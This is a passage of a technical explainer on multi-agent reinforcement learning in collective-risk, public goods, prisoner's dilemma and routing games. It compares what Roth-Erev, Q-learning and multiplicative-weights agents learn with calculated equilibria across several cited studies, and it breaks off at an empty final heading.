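*Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners under Wealth Inequality and Collective Risks* (Merhej, Santos and colleagues, 2021) compares a calculated equilibrium with what learners do. The population has 200 agents with an average wealth of 1. The richest 20 percent hold half of the total, so a rich agent has 2.5 and a poor agent has 0.625. For each game, the simulation draws six agents at random, and each pays either 10 percent of its wealth or nothing. If the payments total less than 0.3, then with probability r, all six lose 70 percent of their remaining wealth.

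A rich agent's payment is 0.25 and a poor agent's is about 0.06. A group therefore meets the target if two rich agents pay, if one rich and one poor agent pay, or if five poor agents pay.

The agents' reward is the change in the logarithm of their wealth, so losing a given percentage hurts a rich agent and a poor agent equally. Paying costs 0.105 and a disaster costs 1.204. An agent's payment helps it only when it is decisive, meaning that the group would have missed the target without it. Paying is therefore worthwhile if

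1.204 × r × (chance of being decisive) > 0.105

which means that the chance of being decisive must exceed 0.0875 / r. This is 29 percent at r = 0.3 and about 10 percent at r = 0.9. If nobody else pays, no payment can be decisive, because even a rich agent's covers only 83 percent of the target. "Nobody pays" is therefore an equilibrium at every level of risk.

Finding all the equilibria among 200 agents would be hard, so Merhej and colleagues look for a class-based equilibrium. They assume that all rich agents pay with one probability and all poor agents with another, which leaves only two unknowns. They calculate each class's expected payoff for pairs of probabilities in steps of 0.001, averaging over the groups an agent might join. They then find the rich agents' best response to each probability that the poor might pay, and vice versa. The two best-response curves cross at the class-based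 equilibria. If there are several, the benchmark is the one with the highest total payoff.

The agents learn by the Roth-Erev rule, which economists developed to describe how people learn in games. Each agent keeps a number called a propensity for each of its two actions. After each game, it shrinks both propensities by 0.1 percent, a form of forgetting, and adds its latest reward to the propensity of the action it took. It chooses between the actions by the exponential rule at a temperature of 1. Merhej and colleagues trained the population for 2.5 million games and required every agent to update at least 30,000 times.

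| | Best class-based equilibrium | Learners |
|---|---|---|
| How often the rich pay, r of 0.3 and above | always | 60–80% |
| How often the poor pay, r of 0.3 and above | at most 40% | 40–50% |
| Groups that meet the target, r of 0.3 and above | more | fewer |
| Groups that meet the target, r = 0.1 | fewer | more |

Merhej and colleagues explain the last row by saying that paying isn't worthwhile at r = 0.1, because an agent gives up 10 percent of its wealth to avoid a disaster that would take 7 percent on average. The logarithmic rewards make this less clear-cut, since they penalize large losses more than proportionally. Each agent's expected reward falls by 0.105 if everyone pays and by 0.120 if nobody does, so the group would be slightly better off if everyone paid.

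But no agent has a reason to pay at this risk, because its payment would have to decide whether the group meets the target in at least 87 percent of games. In randomly drawn groups, a poor agent's payment is never decisive that often. Once the poor stop paying, a rich agent's payment is decisive in at most 41 percent of games, so the rich stop as well. The learners met the target more often than the equilibrium predicts, and they had higher costs.

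### A different equilibrium, or none?

The comparison shows that the learners missed the best class-based equilibrium, but they could still have been at another one. They could also have been at an equilibrium that is not class-based. Merhej and colleagues found that agents of the same class learned different rates, and their graph would not show an equilibrium in which some poor agents always pay while others never do.

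The payoffs are simple enough to check this directly. The table below gives an agent's average loss from each action when the rest of the population pays at roughly the learned rates. The last column gives the payment rate at which the Roth-Erev rule should settle.

| Risk r | Agent | Loss if it pays | Loss if it doesn't pay | Best response | Resting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Rich | 0.12 | 0.20 | always pay | 63% |
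| 0.3 | Poor | 0.28 | 0.20 | never pay | 42% |
| 0.9 | Rich | 0.12 | 0.49 | always pay | 80% |
| 0.9 | Poor | 0.49 | 0.48 | never pay | 49% |

Any rich agent could lose less by paying every time, and any poor agent by never paying, although the poor agent's gain is tiny at r = 0.9. The learners are therefore not at an equilibrium. Dropping the class restriction wouldn't change this, because in randomly drawn groups an agent's best response depends almost entirely on the average rates of the two classes, not on how rates vary within a class.

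Merhej and colleagues describe the benchmark as a point from which no player gains by deviating alone, as in any Nash equilibrium, but their equations compare payoffs when a whole class, rich or poor, changes its rate together. If agents change one at a time and the rich always pay, the poor have no reason to pay more than about 8 percent of the time at a risk of r = 0.3. Groups would then meet the target about 49 percent of the time, which is close to what the learners achieve. Whether the learners underperform at this risk therefore depends on which definition of equilibrium the researcher uses.

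At r = 0.9, the same calculation gives three equilibria in which the rich always pay. In these, the poor pay 33, 61 or 91 percent of the time, and groups meet the target 69, 80 or 98 percent of the time, respectively. At their resting rates, groups of learners would meet the target about 66 percent of the time, slightly less often than in the worst equilibrium.

### Why the rates drift towards the middle

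The resting rates in the table follow from how the Roth-Erev rule handles losses. A propensity stops changing when the agent forgets as much of it in each game as it adds on average. Since the agent forgets a thousandth per game, the propensity for an action settles at

−1,000 × (how often the agent takes the action) × (average loss from the action)

Propensities are then far below zero, around −75 for a rich agent at r = 0.3. At a temperature of 1, a gap of only 5 between the two propensities would make the agent choose one action more than 99 percent of the time. The agent can keep using both actions only if their propensities are nearly equal, which requires

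rate of paying × loss from paying ≈ rate of not paying × loss from not paying

The agent therefore makes each choice in inverse proportion to its average loss. A rich agent at r = 0.3 loses an average of 0.12 when it pays and 0.20 when it doesn't, so it pays about 63 percent of the time, even though paying every time would be better. The calculated rates match the reported ones at both ends of the range.

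The rule is supposed to reinforce actions that have worked well, but no reward in this game is above zero, so an agent can only weaken actions. If a rich agent paid in every game, its losses from paying would accumulate while it forgot its losses from not paying, and it would start to skip payments again. This doesn't happen with a Q-value, because it is an average and doesn't grow with use.

A lower temperature wouldn't solve the problem, because it would only bring the two propensities closer together. Longer training wouldn't help either, because an agent's memory covers about a thousand games and each agent had already played at least thirty thousand.

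The rule makes this game a poor test of whether learners in general can find the best equilibrium. The simulation could still be a good model of people. Merhej and colleagues chose the rule because it has described human learning well, and they wanted to understand how such learners behave.

### When agents misjudge the risk

In their follow-up, Merhej, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Wealth Inequality and Diversity in Individual Risk*, also study agents that disagree about the risk. Everyone starts with the same wealth. Half of the agents train as if the probability of disaster were r − δ and the other half as if it were r + δ, so their average view is correct. The authors then test the learned behaviour at the true risk r. (*Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (2022) studies the related case in which the risk itself differs between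 agents.)

At a risk of r = 0.5, agents contributed less and met the target less often as their disagreement about the risk (δ) grew, even though their average estimate of it stayed correct. A disagreement of 0.1 made little difference when the risk was 0.3 or more. At a risk of 0.1, however, agents who overestimated the risk contributed about 45 percent of the time, while those who trained with no risk contributed about 3 percent of the time.

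The 3 percent figure is close to the equilibrium of the game those agents trained on, in which paying is never worthwhile. They lost nothing by not paying, so they paid occasionally only because of the temperature. The same rule therefore brought these agents close to their best response, although it had kept rich agents away from theirs.

The follow-up also explains how unequal wealth leads to failure. The unequal population paid about as much in total as the equal one but missed the target up to twice as often. A quarter of its groups contained only poor agents, and five of them had to pay for the group to reach the target. At the rates these agents learned for r = 0.3, about 95 percent of such groups failed.

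The equal population lost its advantage in larger groups. The share of its groups that met the target fell from 85 percent for pairs to around 40 percent for groups of 20, because more agents had to pay at once. In the unequal population, the share stayed near 50 percent. Coordination became harder there too, but fewer groups consisted entirely of poor agents, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

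### When every member has to pay

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in the All-or-Nothing Public Goods game on Networks*, Meylahn (2025) studies agents who play with their neighbours under a stricter threshold, which requires everyone in the group to contribute. An agent that doesn't contribute receives 1. An agent that contributes receives λ if everyone else in the group does too, and nothing otherwise. Each agent has its own λ, which is at least 1 and is redrawn for every game, and sees it before deciding.

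These agents know the payoff rule and learn only how their neighbours behave. Each keeps an estimate x of the probability that another agent will contribute. After each game, it moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the share of others who contributed. In a group of k agents, it estimates the probability that all the others will contribute as x^(k−1), so it contributes if λ × x^(k−1) is at least 1. This is a best response to its estimate, whereas the Roth-Erev rule balances losses.

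Everyone contributing and nobody contributing are both equilibria, and Meylahn proves that any connected network eventually ends up in one of them for good. From any starting point, there is a positive probability that a finite run of games brings all the estimates close to 0 or all of them close to 1. Once they are close to 0, for example, every further game without contributions lowers them again, and the chance of a contribution shrinks so fast that there is a positive probability of never seeing another one. If the network does escape, it will get another chance to be trapped, so it can't keep escaping forever.

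Group size largely determines which equilibrium the agents reach. Meylahn's simulations use 50 agents and a distribution of λ for which an agent contributes with probability x^((k−1)/4), where x is the agent's estimate of how often others contribute and k is the group size. If every estimate is 0.5, agents in groups of three contribute about 71 percent of the time, so they see more contributions than they expected and raise their estimates. With the same estimates, agents in groups of seven contribute about 35 percent of the time, and their estimates fall. In groups of five, the contribution rate equals the estimate, so neither equilibrium has an advantage.

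The simulations ran 500 times for each network, for up to 10 million rounds. In the ring networks, every agent has the same number of neighbours. In the random networks, agents are placed at random points in a square with sides of length 1 and linked to every other agent within a given radius.

| Network | Everyone contributes | Nobody contributes | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, 2 neighbours | 100% | 0% | 0% |
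| Ring, 4 neighbours | 50.8% | 49.2% | 0% |
| Ring, 6 or 8 neighbours | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Random, radius 0.15 | 48% | 0% | 52% |
| Random, radius 0.20 | 0% | 36.6% | 63.4% |
| Random, radius 0.25 | 0% | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Random, radius 0.30 | 0% | 99.4% | 0.6% |

Many of the random networks hadn't settled when the simulation stopped. They had crowded areas, where large groups kept estimates low, and sparse areas, where small groups kept them high. Meylahn followed two further runs over time. In both, the sum of the estimates quickly reached a steady level, fluctuated around it for a long time, and then jumped to the state in which everyone contributes. A researcher who stopped either run before the jump could easily have mistaken the mixture of contributors and non-contributors for the final outcome.

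## What changes when agents remember earlier rounds?

In a single round of the linear game, contributing always lowers an agent's own payoff. When the game is repeated and agents can react to earlier rounds, an agent that keeps its token in one round may lose the others' contributions later. Contributing can then be in an agent's own interest, and the game gains many equilibria besides the one in which nobody contributes.

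### Why almost any contribution can be an equilibrium

Suppose the four agents in the linear game with a return of 0.4 all use the grim strategy. Each pays a fraction x of its token as long as everyone did so in the previous round, and otherwise pays nothing. An agent that goes along with this earns 1 + 0.6x in every round. An agent that keeps its whole token while the other three pay earns 1 + 1.2x once, and then 1 per round because nobody contributes again. With a discount factor of γ, going along is at least as good if

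(1 + 0.6x) / (1 − γ) ≥ 1 + 1.2x + γ / (1 − γ)

The x cancels, which leaves γ ≥ 0.5. Every contribution from nothing to the whole token is therefore an equilibrium for agents that value the future at least this much.

The contributions don't have to be equal either. Three agents could contribute everything each round while the fourth contributes nothing, with all contributions ending if any of the three stops. While all three contribute, each earns 1.2 per round and the free-rider earns 2.2. A contributor that stopped would earn 1.8 once and 1 per round from then on, so contributing is worthwhile if γ is at least 0.75. Two agents can't support two free-riders this way, because each contributor would earn 0.8 per round, and an agent can always get at least 1 by keeping its token.

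Under the folk theorem, nearly any payoff that leaves each player at least what it can secure alone is possible at a Nash equilibrium if the game is long enough (Wolfe and Plotkin 2026, *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*). Wolfe and Plotkin add that the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. With four learners, average contributions of 0, 40 and 100 percent are all compatible with equilibrium, so a researcher can no longer refute the theory from the contribution level alone.

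The argument fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody contributes in that round because there are no later rounds to influence. Contributing in the round before it then can't change what happens next either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Simulations do stop after a fixed number of rounds, but a Q-learner's update always adds the discounted value of the next situation, as if the game continued forever.

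### Threats that agents would carry out

Some Nash equilibria depend on threats that would leave an agent worse off if it carried them out than if it didn't. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats. It is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches when everyone follows the strategies.

Tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, fails this test. In the two-player game from earlier, an agent that cooperates loses 1 and gives the other agent 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, two agents playing tit-for-tat cooperate forever and each earns 2 per round, worth 20 in total. Neither gains by defecting, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if Bob defects once by mistake, tit-for-tat requires Alice to defect next while Bob goes back to cooperating, and from then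 on they take turns defecting. Alice's payoffs of 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on are worth about 11, whereas she would get 20 if she ignored the mistake.

Making the players less patient doesn't make tit-for-tat stable. If a player who cooperates gives up c and the other player gains b, punishing is worthwhile only when the discount factor γ is below c/b, but cooperating in the first place is worthwhile only when γ is above c/b, so the two conditions can't both hold. Geng and colleagues accordingly find that tit-for-tat is not a resting point for learners.

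The grim strategy passes the test, because keeping one's token is a best response once nobody else will contribute. However, its punishment also hurts the agents that carry it out, so a group of people might agree to start over. *How to cooperate in the emissions game* proves that, under certain conditions, players in a repeated public goods game can have an agreement that no player or group gains by leaving or can persuade the others to renegotiate. Learning programs in these experiments can't negotiate, so subgame perfection is usually the strictest standard researchers apply.

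This standard is hard for a learner to meet. An agent that cooperates nearly all the time rarely sees what happens after a defection, so its estimates for those situations rest on few, often old, observations. It can behave optimally while cooperation lasts and still respond badly to a defection.

### How close do groups of Q-learners come?

In *Algorithmic Learning in Local and Global Public Goods Games*, Herings, Michaelides and Seel (2026) directly measure what changes when agents remember earlier rounds in two infinitely repeated public goods games. In the global game, an agent's reward in each round depends on the contributions of all the other agents. In the local game, which Eshel, Samuelson and Shaked introduced in 1998, the reward depends only on the contributions of the agent's neighbours.

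The paper first derives every symmetric subgame-perfect equilibrium in which agents use fixed rules based on their own information. These equilibria depend on the cost of contributing, the discount factor and the probability of a tremble (an unintended move). The paper then simulates Q-learners under different settings and compares their learned strategies with three increasingly strict standards.

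- One-shot deviation optimality: no agent gains by departing from its strategy once and then returning to it.
- Nash equilibrium in private stationary strategies: no agent gains by switching to a different fixed rule.
- Subgame-perfect Nash equilibrium in private stationary strategies: the strategies also remain best responses from every situation the game could reach.

Deviating from a strategy in one round can lower an agent's total payoff even when deviating permanently would raise it. Suppose Alice always cooperates, Bob plays grim, and the discount factor is 0.3 in the game with b = 3 and c = 1. Alice gets about 2.86 by cooperating forever. If she defected once and then went back to cooperating, she would get about 2.57, because Bob would defect in every later round. If she defected in every round, she would get 3.

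For each standard, Herings and colleagues also construct a measure of how close a set of strategies comes to meeting it. These measures help distinguish a learner that misses an equilibrium by a tiny amount of payoff from one that has learned something badly wrong.

Almost none of the simulations reached a subgame-perfect equilibrium. A moderate share reached a Nash equilibrium in the global game. In many outcomes, especially in the local game, at least one agent could have done better by changing a single move.

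The agents typically learned conditional cooperation, contributing as long as others did, and backed it with moderate punishment. So in the global game, some of the groups that contributed more than the one-round prediction were at a different equilibrium, and the rest were at none. Testing for profitable deviations distinguishes these two kinds of group, which the level of contributions would not.

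Cooperation was higher in the global game, where the agents coordinated more easily on these conditional strategies. One possible reason is that an agent in the local game can't punish one neighbour without also withholding its contribution from the others. Neighbours that did nothing wrong may then contribute less, and the drop in contributions can spread. In the global game, all agents share one pool, so a drop in contributions reaches them all at once and they can respond together.

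Agents that learn by imitation show the opposite pattern. In a global pool everyone receives the same benefit, so free-riders always earn more than contributors, and imitators copy the free-riders. In a local game, contributors surrounded by other contributors can earn more than free-riders surrounded by free-riders, so contributing can spread. *Altruism and Local Interaction* (Hedlund, 2012) studies imitators arranged in a circle and finds that contributors can survive alongside free-riders as long as the benefit doesn't reach everyone. Once agents also experiment, contributing eventually dies out unless each contribution benefits only a small part of the population. A Q-learner compares its own actions with each other rather than comparing itself with its neighbours, so clustering doesn't help it in the same way.

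### Two players and one round of memory

An agent that remembers one round of a game with two players and two actions can be in only four situations, and its strategy is a choice of action in each. The table lists the most important strategies, with C for cooperating and D for defecting. The last column gives the condition under which two agents with the same strategy are at a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

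| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only I cooperated | Only the other cooperated | Both defected | Equilibrium if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | always |
| Grim | C | D | D | D | γ > c/b |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | never, apart from an exact tie |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C | γ > c/(b − c) |
| Win-shift, lose-shift | D | D | D | C | never |

Geng and colleagues derive the conditions under which grim and win-stay, lose-shift are stable under learning. They prove that a pair of strategies is a stable resting point for Q-learners if, in every situation, the chosen action earns strictly more than the alternative. The same test works for their actor-critic learners.

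Both formulas come from comparing one defection with continued cooperation. Against grim, a defector saves c now and loses b − c in every later round, so the discounted loss exceeds the saving when γ > c/b. Against win-stay, lose-shift, both players defect in the next round and then, because their moves match, return to cooperation. The defector saves c now and loses b − c only once, so the condition becomes γ × (b − c) > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the discount factor must be above 0.33 for grim and above 0.5 for win-stay, lose-shift.

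Grim has the easier condition, but Geng and colleagues find that it becomes unstable when the discount factor γ is large and exploration is rare, while learners in their simulations robustly arrive at win-stay, lose-shift. Grim becomes unstable because a patient agent can gain by trying to escape punishment. Under grim with one round of memory, two defecting agents return to cooperation if both happen to cooperate in the same round. A patient agent may therefore do better to keep cooperating, losing 1 per round, in the hope that its partner cooperates at random. With b = 3, c = 1 and an exploration rate of 0.1, this becomes worthwhile when γ exceeds about 0.97. The agent then stops defecting after defection, so it is no longer playing grim.

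### How learners can climb out of defection

Always defecting remains an equilibrium at every discount factor, so the existence of a cooperative equilibrium doesn't explain how agents come to cooperate. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that Q-learners can start at defection and end at win-stay, lose-shift. The agents train in self-play, so both players are copies of one agent and share one set of Q-values.

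The proof is easiest to follow when the agents make no random moves. This example uses the payoffs from Banchio and Mantegazza's game at g = 1.8, where mutual cooperation earns each player 3.6 and mutual defection earns each 2, with a discount factor of 0.6. The agents initially value defecting at 7 and cooperating at 6 after mutual defection, and defecting at 8.5 and cooperating at 8 after mutual cooperation. They start by defecting.

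1. Both agents defect in every round and earn 2. Earning 2 forever is worth 2 / (1 − 0.6) = 5, so their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls from 7 towards 5. When it passes 6, they start to cooperate after mutual defection.
2. They cooperate and earn 3.6, but after mutual cooperation they still prefer to defect, so they alternate between the two. Defecting after mutual cooperation now leads to payoffs of 2, 3.6, 2, 3.6 and so on, which are worth 6.5. The estimate for it falls from 8.5 towards 6.5 and eventually passes 8.
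3. The agents now cooperate after mutual cooperation too. They earn 3.6 in every round, and their estimate for cooperating rises from 8 towards 9, so they have no reason to change again.

This works only if the starting values are optimistic. The agents must value cooperating after mutual defection above 5, or they would never try it. They must also value cooperating after mutual cooperation above 6.5, or they would stay in the alternating pattern of step 2. Bertrand and colleagues suggest first training the agent against a partner that moves at random. This partner cooperates half the time, so the agent learns to expect more reward than mutual defection gives.

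In this version of the proof, the agents don't learn to punish defection. They are identical and make no random moves, so they always make the same choice and never experience a round in which only one of them cooperates. They would defect after such a round only because their initial values made them defect in every situation. The strategy they end up with, win-stay, lose-shift, is still an equilibrium because in this game it requires only a discount factor above 0.125.

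With occasional random moves, the agents do visit those situations. Bertrand and colleagues prove that if exploration and the learning rate are low enough, the agents reach a cooperative strategy with high probability. They count both win-stay, lose-shift and the alternating strategy from step 2 as cooperative, although agents playing the alternating strategy defect half the time. In 100 simulations at each setting, cooperation was most common when exploration and the learning rate were low. It never emerged when agents chose the action they valued less in 20 percent of moves (an exploration rate of 0.4). A version with a neural network in place of the table of Q-values also learned win-stay, lose-shift, after about 6,000 training steps.

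Self-play is a strong assumption because two agents that share their estimates aren't independent learners and change strategy at the same moment. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge this as their main limitation and point to simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which agents learned separately. Those agents moved between several strategies but mostly played win-stay, lose-shift. Meylahn and Schafer (2026) therefore ask what fraction of the time two Q-learners spend in cooperative strategies, instead of which strategy they finally adopt. They show that cooperative strategies can dominate by this measure, and they derive a boundary that, in simulations, predicted well when defection would not dominate.

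### Algorithms compared with people

In *Algorithmic Cooperation* (2026), Kasberger, Martin and colleagues trained pairs of separate Q-learners on the same repeated games that economists use in laboratory experiments. In each round, a player earned 25 if both defected, 50 if it defected alone, 12 if it cooperated alone, and 32, 40 or 48 if both cooperated. The discount factor was 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95, which in the experiments with people was the probability that the game would continue after each round. The researchers ran new experiments with 240 people for four of the twelve combinations of cooperation reward and discount factor, and used earlier experiments for the rest.

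In the main version, the Q-learners remembered one round. Exploration began at 100 percent and faded away. Training ended when neither agent had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds. The authors then recorded 1,000 rounds of play, and repeated this 1,000 times for each combination. The table gives cooperation rates, with Q-learners first and people second.

| Discount factor | Reward of 32 | Reward of 40 | Reward of 48 |
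|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% / 8% | 0% / 21% | 3% / 45% |
| 0.75 | 0% / 19% | 0.4% / 60% | 31% / 68% |
| 0.90 | 9% / 36% | 39% / 80% | 66% / 89% |
| 0.95 | 38% / 52% | 55% / 83% | 60% / 88% |

People cooperated more than the Q-learners in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Grim is an equilibrium in every game except the one in the top left, yet the Q-learners almost never cooperated in several of the others. The existence of a cooperative equilibrium was not enough to produce cooperation among either Q-learners or people.

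People and the Q-learners also used different strategies. When the discount factor was at least 0.9 and the reward at least 40, tit-for-tat and grim together made up an estimated 83 to 95 percent of people's strategies. The Q-learners cooperated mainly through win-stay/lose-shift and win-shift/lose-shift. Win-shift/lose-shift was their most common strategy in the two games that rewarded cooperation most, which had a reward of 48 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95.

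Two agents playing win-shift, lose-shift alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Either could easily do better by defecting when it is time to cooperate, which earns 50 rather than 48. Both agents would defect in the next round anyway, so the deviation doesn't reduce later earnings. Kasberger and colleagues attribute the agents' failure to deviate to outdated estimates. An agent rarely defects alone, and its estimate of what follows can date from a period when both agents always defected, which makes defecting alone seem worse than it is. Outdated estimates also produce cooperation in games without memory, so adding memory doesn't remove the problem.

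An average cooperation rate can hide these differences. The 60 percent in the bottom right of the table is an average over pairs that alternate, which are not at an equilibrium, and pairs that play win-stay, lose-shift, which are at a cooperative equilibrium.

More exploration increased cooperation only in some games. In the main version, random moves alone would test each entry in an agent's table about 20 times. At 1,000 tests per entry and a discount factor of 0.95, cooperation rose to about 85 percent for a reward of 40 and 91 percent for a reward of 48, slightly above the rates for people. For a reward of 32, it fell from 38 to about 8 percent, and 92 percent of the agents always defected.

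Win-stay, lose-shift isn't an equilibrium in the game behind the last result, though Kasberger and colleagues consider it one and find the result notable for that reason. An agent that defects once against it earns 50 and then 25, while an agent that keeps cooperating earns 32 in both rounds, so defecting earns more at any discount factor. The agents that explored more had stopped using a strategy that wasn't in their interest. This doesn't explain what happened with a reward of 40 and a discount factor of 0.9, where win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium but more exploration still cut cooperation from 39 to about 20 percent.

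These Q-learners didn't need optimistic initial values to cooperate. Their initial values were equivalent to earning about 6 per round, less than the worst payoff in the game. Heavy early exploration probably replaced those values long before the agents settled, and other initial values led to much the same strategies. Longer memory didn't help much. An agent that remembers three rounds has 64 situations to learn about, compared with four for an agent that remembers one. In the game with a reward of 48 and a discount factor of 0.9, the cooperation rate was 52 percent with three rounds of memory and 66 percent with one.

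Changing partners mattered more. People in these experiments change partners between games, but the Q-learners had kept the same partner throughout. When Kasberger and colleagues put Q-learners in groups of ten and changed their partners after each game, cooperation stayed below 10 percent unless the discount factor was 0.95 and the reward was at least 40. The agents no longer used win-shift, lose-shift, and those that cooperated mostly used grim. Training also took longer in these groups, which could explain part of the change.

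Agents with changing partners could still cooperate if they knew each other's reputations. Geng and colleagues study a population in which an agent sees its partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise assumes the reputation is good. Cooperating gives an agent a good reputation and defecting a bad one. If agents always defect against partners they know have bad reputations, cooperating with the rest is stable when γ × q > c/b. With b = 3, c = 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, this requires agents to see reputations more than about 37 percent of the time.

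### Do pricing programs really punish?

Competing firms that keep prices high are also cooperating, at their customers' expense, so economists have studied whether pricing programs learn to do this. Kasberger and colleagues recount that Calvano and colleagues, and separately Klein, found Q-learners charging high prices. After one program undercut the other, prices dropped and then gradually recovered, which looks like punishment. But Asker and colleagues found that prices quickly fell to the one-round equilibrium when programs also updated their estimates for prices they hadn't charged. That suggests the high prices came from outdated estimates, as in the coupling that occurs without memory. Failed learning can't be the whole explanation, though, because *Reinforcement learning and collusion* gives conditions under which programs that react to more than the last period's price can settle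 at a collusive equilibrium and never settle at the one-round equilibrium. To tell collusion from failed learning, a researcher therefore can't rely on a price drop after undercutting and has to check whether each program's strategy is a best response, including during the price war.

### When agents learn at different speeds

Wolfe and Plotkin study learners that adjust a strategy directly instead of estimating the value of each action. A strategy has two probabilities: p, the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after the other player defected. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0. At each learning step, each agent plays a long repeated game with every member of the population, then moves p and q in the direction that raises its average payoff fastest. Its learning rate determines how far it moves them.

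Whether an agent gains by cooperating more depends on how strongly its partner responds. If the partner's p exceeds its q by r, each extra act of cooperation lowers the agent's payoff by c but leads to r extra acts by the partner, which raise it by b × r. The agent therefore gains by cooperating more when r is above c/b, which was 0.5 in the main simulations.

In one experiment, 2,500 agents started with random strategies. When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, they all ended up defecting and earned almost nothing. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the agents approached generous tit-for-tat. They almost always cooperated after cooperation and cooperated about half the time after defection, and they earned nearly as much as if everyone always cooperated.

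This happens because agents start with random strategies, which respond weakly to what others do, so at first every agent gains by lowering both p and q. Fast learners soon stop cooperating. Slow learners change much less in this period, and by the time they adapt, the population has become so unforgiving that they gain mainly by lowering q. Some of them therefore end up with a low q but still a high p, which is close to tit-for-tat. If there are enough of these agents, cooperating becomes worthwhile for the others.

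Two further simulations support this account. In the first, Wolfe and Plotkin let a population with varied rates run until q had collapsed, then gave every agent the same low rate. The population still ended up cooperating. In the second, they let a population with equal rates reach the same point, then varied the rates. That population still ended up defecting.

Generous tit-for-tat is an equilibrium in which r is exactly c/b, so a partner earns the same whatever it does. Since agents neither gain nor lose by deviating, small disturbances can push the population away from the equilibrium. In 500 simulations of such disturbances for each type of population, populations with varied learning rates always recovered their high p, and populations with equal rates never did.

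These agents use more information than independent learners do, since the direction of each agent's update depends on its payoffs against everyone's current strategy. The large population also matters. With only ten agents, outcomes were mixed across much of the range of costs and benefits tested. Small random errors in the updates could also lead a large population with equal rates to cooperate, while two agents with the same errors still ended up defecting. The agents play in pairs, so each can withhold cooperation from a defector without affecting anyone else. An agent that contributes to a common pool can't do this, because withholding its contribution also punishes the agents that contributed.

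## Does learning settle down at all?

Learners at a Nash equilibrium have no reason to change, but some never reach one or don't stay at one. The clearest examples come from congestion games, in which agents choose among shared resources, such as roads or servers, and each resource gets worse as more agents use it. Each of these games has a potential, a number that falls whenever one agent switches to a resource that is better for it. If agents switch one at a time, the potential falls until nobody can gain by switching, which is a Nash equilibrium. When many agents switch at once, the potential may not fall, so they may not reach an equilibrium.

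### Two identical roads

Suppose 1,500 drivers choose between two identical roads every day, and each driver on a road adds 0.02 minutes to the trip of everyone on it. If a share x of the drivers takes the first road, trips take 30x minutes on that road and 30(1 − x) minutes on the other. At equilibrium, which is also the social optimum, half the drivers take each road and every trip takes 15 minutes.

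The drivers learn by multiplicative weights. Each driver keeps a weight for each road and picks a road with probability proportional to its weight. After each day, the driver multiplies each weight by exp(−η × trip time), where η is the step size, so the slower road loses more weight. Each driver sees the trip times on both roads, so outdated estimates can't cause problems here.

If all drivers start with the same weights, x is both the probability that a driver picks the first road and the share of drivers who do. The log-odds of x, ln(x / (1 − x)), then fall each day by

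a(2x − 1), where a = η × 0.02 × number of drivers

With a step size of 0.1, a is 3 for 1,500 drivers and 6 for 3,000 drivers. The table shows the share of drivers on the first road when 60 percent start there.

| Drivers | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (a = 3) | 60% | 45% | 52% | 49% | 51% | 50% |
| 3,000 (a = 6) | 60% | 31% | 81% | 9% | 93% | 7% |

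To see why the larger population fails to settle, let d be the gap between x and one half. Near the even split, the log-odds are about 4d and they fall by 2ad each day, so

next day's gap = (1 − a/2) × d

The gap shrinks only if 1 − a/2 lies between −1 and 1, so a must be below 4. When a is below 2, the drivers approach the even split from one side. When a is between 2 and 4, they overshoot it every day, but by less each time. Above 4, they overshoot by more each time. At a step size of 0.1, a reaches 4 with 2,000 drivers. A larger population matters because it increases the difference in trip times, so 3,000 drivers on roads twice as wide would settle just as 1,500 do here.

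*The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019), which uses a parameter equal to 2a, proves that when a is at most 4, drivers reach the even split from any starting point with both roads in use. It also proves that above 4, almost every starting point leads to a two-day cycle. At a = 6, 93 percent of drivers take one road on one day, and 93 percent take the other road the next. The average trip takes 52 minutes, compared with 30 at equilibrium. As a grows, the average trip time approaches its worst possible value, which occurs when everyone takes the same road.

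### Unequal roads and chaos

If one road is better than the other, the equilibrium share b on the first road is no longer one half, and the log-odds fall by 2a(x − b) each day. Here a is calculated from the average of the two roads' delays per driver. The equilibrium becomes unstable when a exceeds 1 / (b(1 − b)), which is 4 for an even split and about 4.8 when b is 70 percent. The drivers then fall into a two-day cycle. As a rises further, Chotibut and colleagues find a four-day cycle and eventually no regular pattern.

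They prove that for any uneven equilibrium, a large enough a produces a three-day cycle. By a theorem of Li and Yorke, a system of this kind with a three-day cycle also has cycles of every other length and is chaotic. Chaotic in their sense means that there is an uncountable set of starting points for which the paths from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate. At some values of a, many starting points still lead to a regular cycle instead of chaotic traffic.

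The average share on each road still converges exactly to the equilibrium, whatever the value of a. After T days, the log-odds have changed by −2a times the sum of the daily gaps between x and b. Chotibut and colleagues show that x eventually stays within fixed limits away from 0 and 1, so the log-odds stay bounded, and so does the sum of the gaps. The average gap is that sum divided by T, so it shrinks to zero as T grows.

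On average, the 3,000 drivers in the example therefore look as if they had reached equilibrium. Each road carries half the traffic and has an average trip time of 30 minutes. But each day most drivers are on the crowded road, so their own trips average 52 minutes. A driver who picked one road and stayed on it would average 30 minutes. The 22-minute difference is the driver's regret, which measures how much worse the driver did than they would have with the best single choice in hindsight.

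### Can smaller steps fix it?

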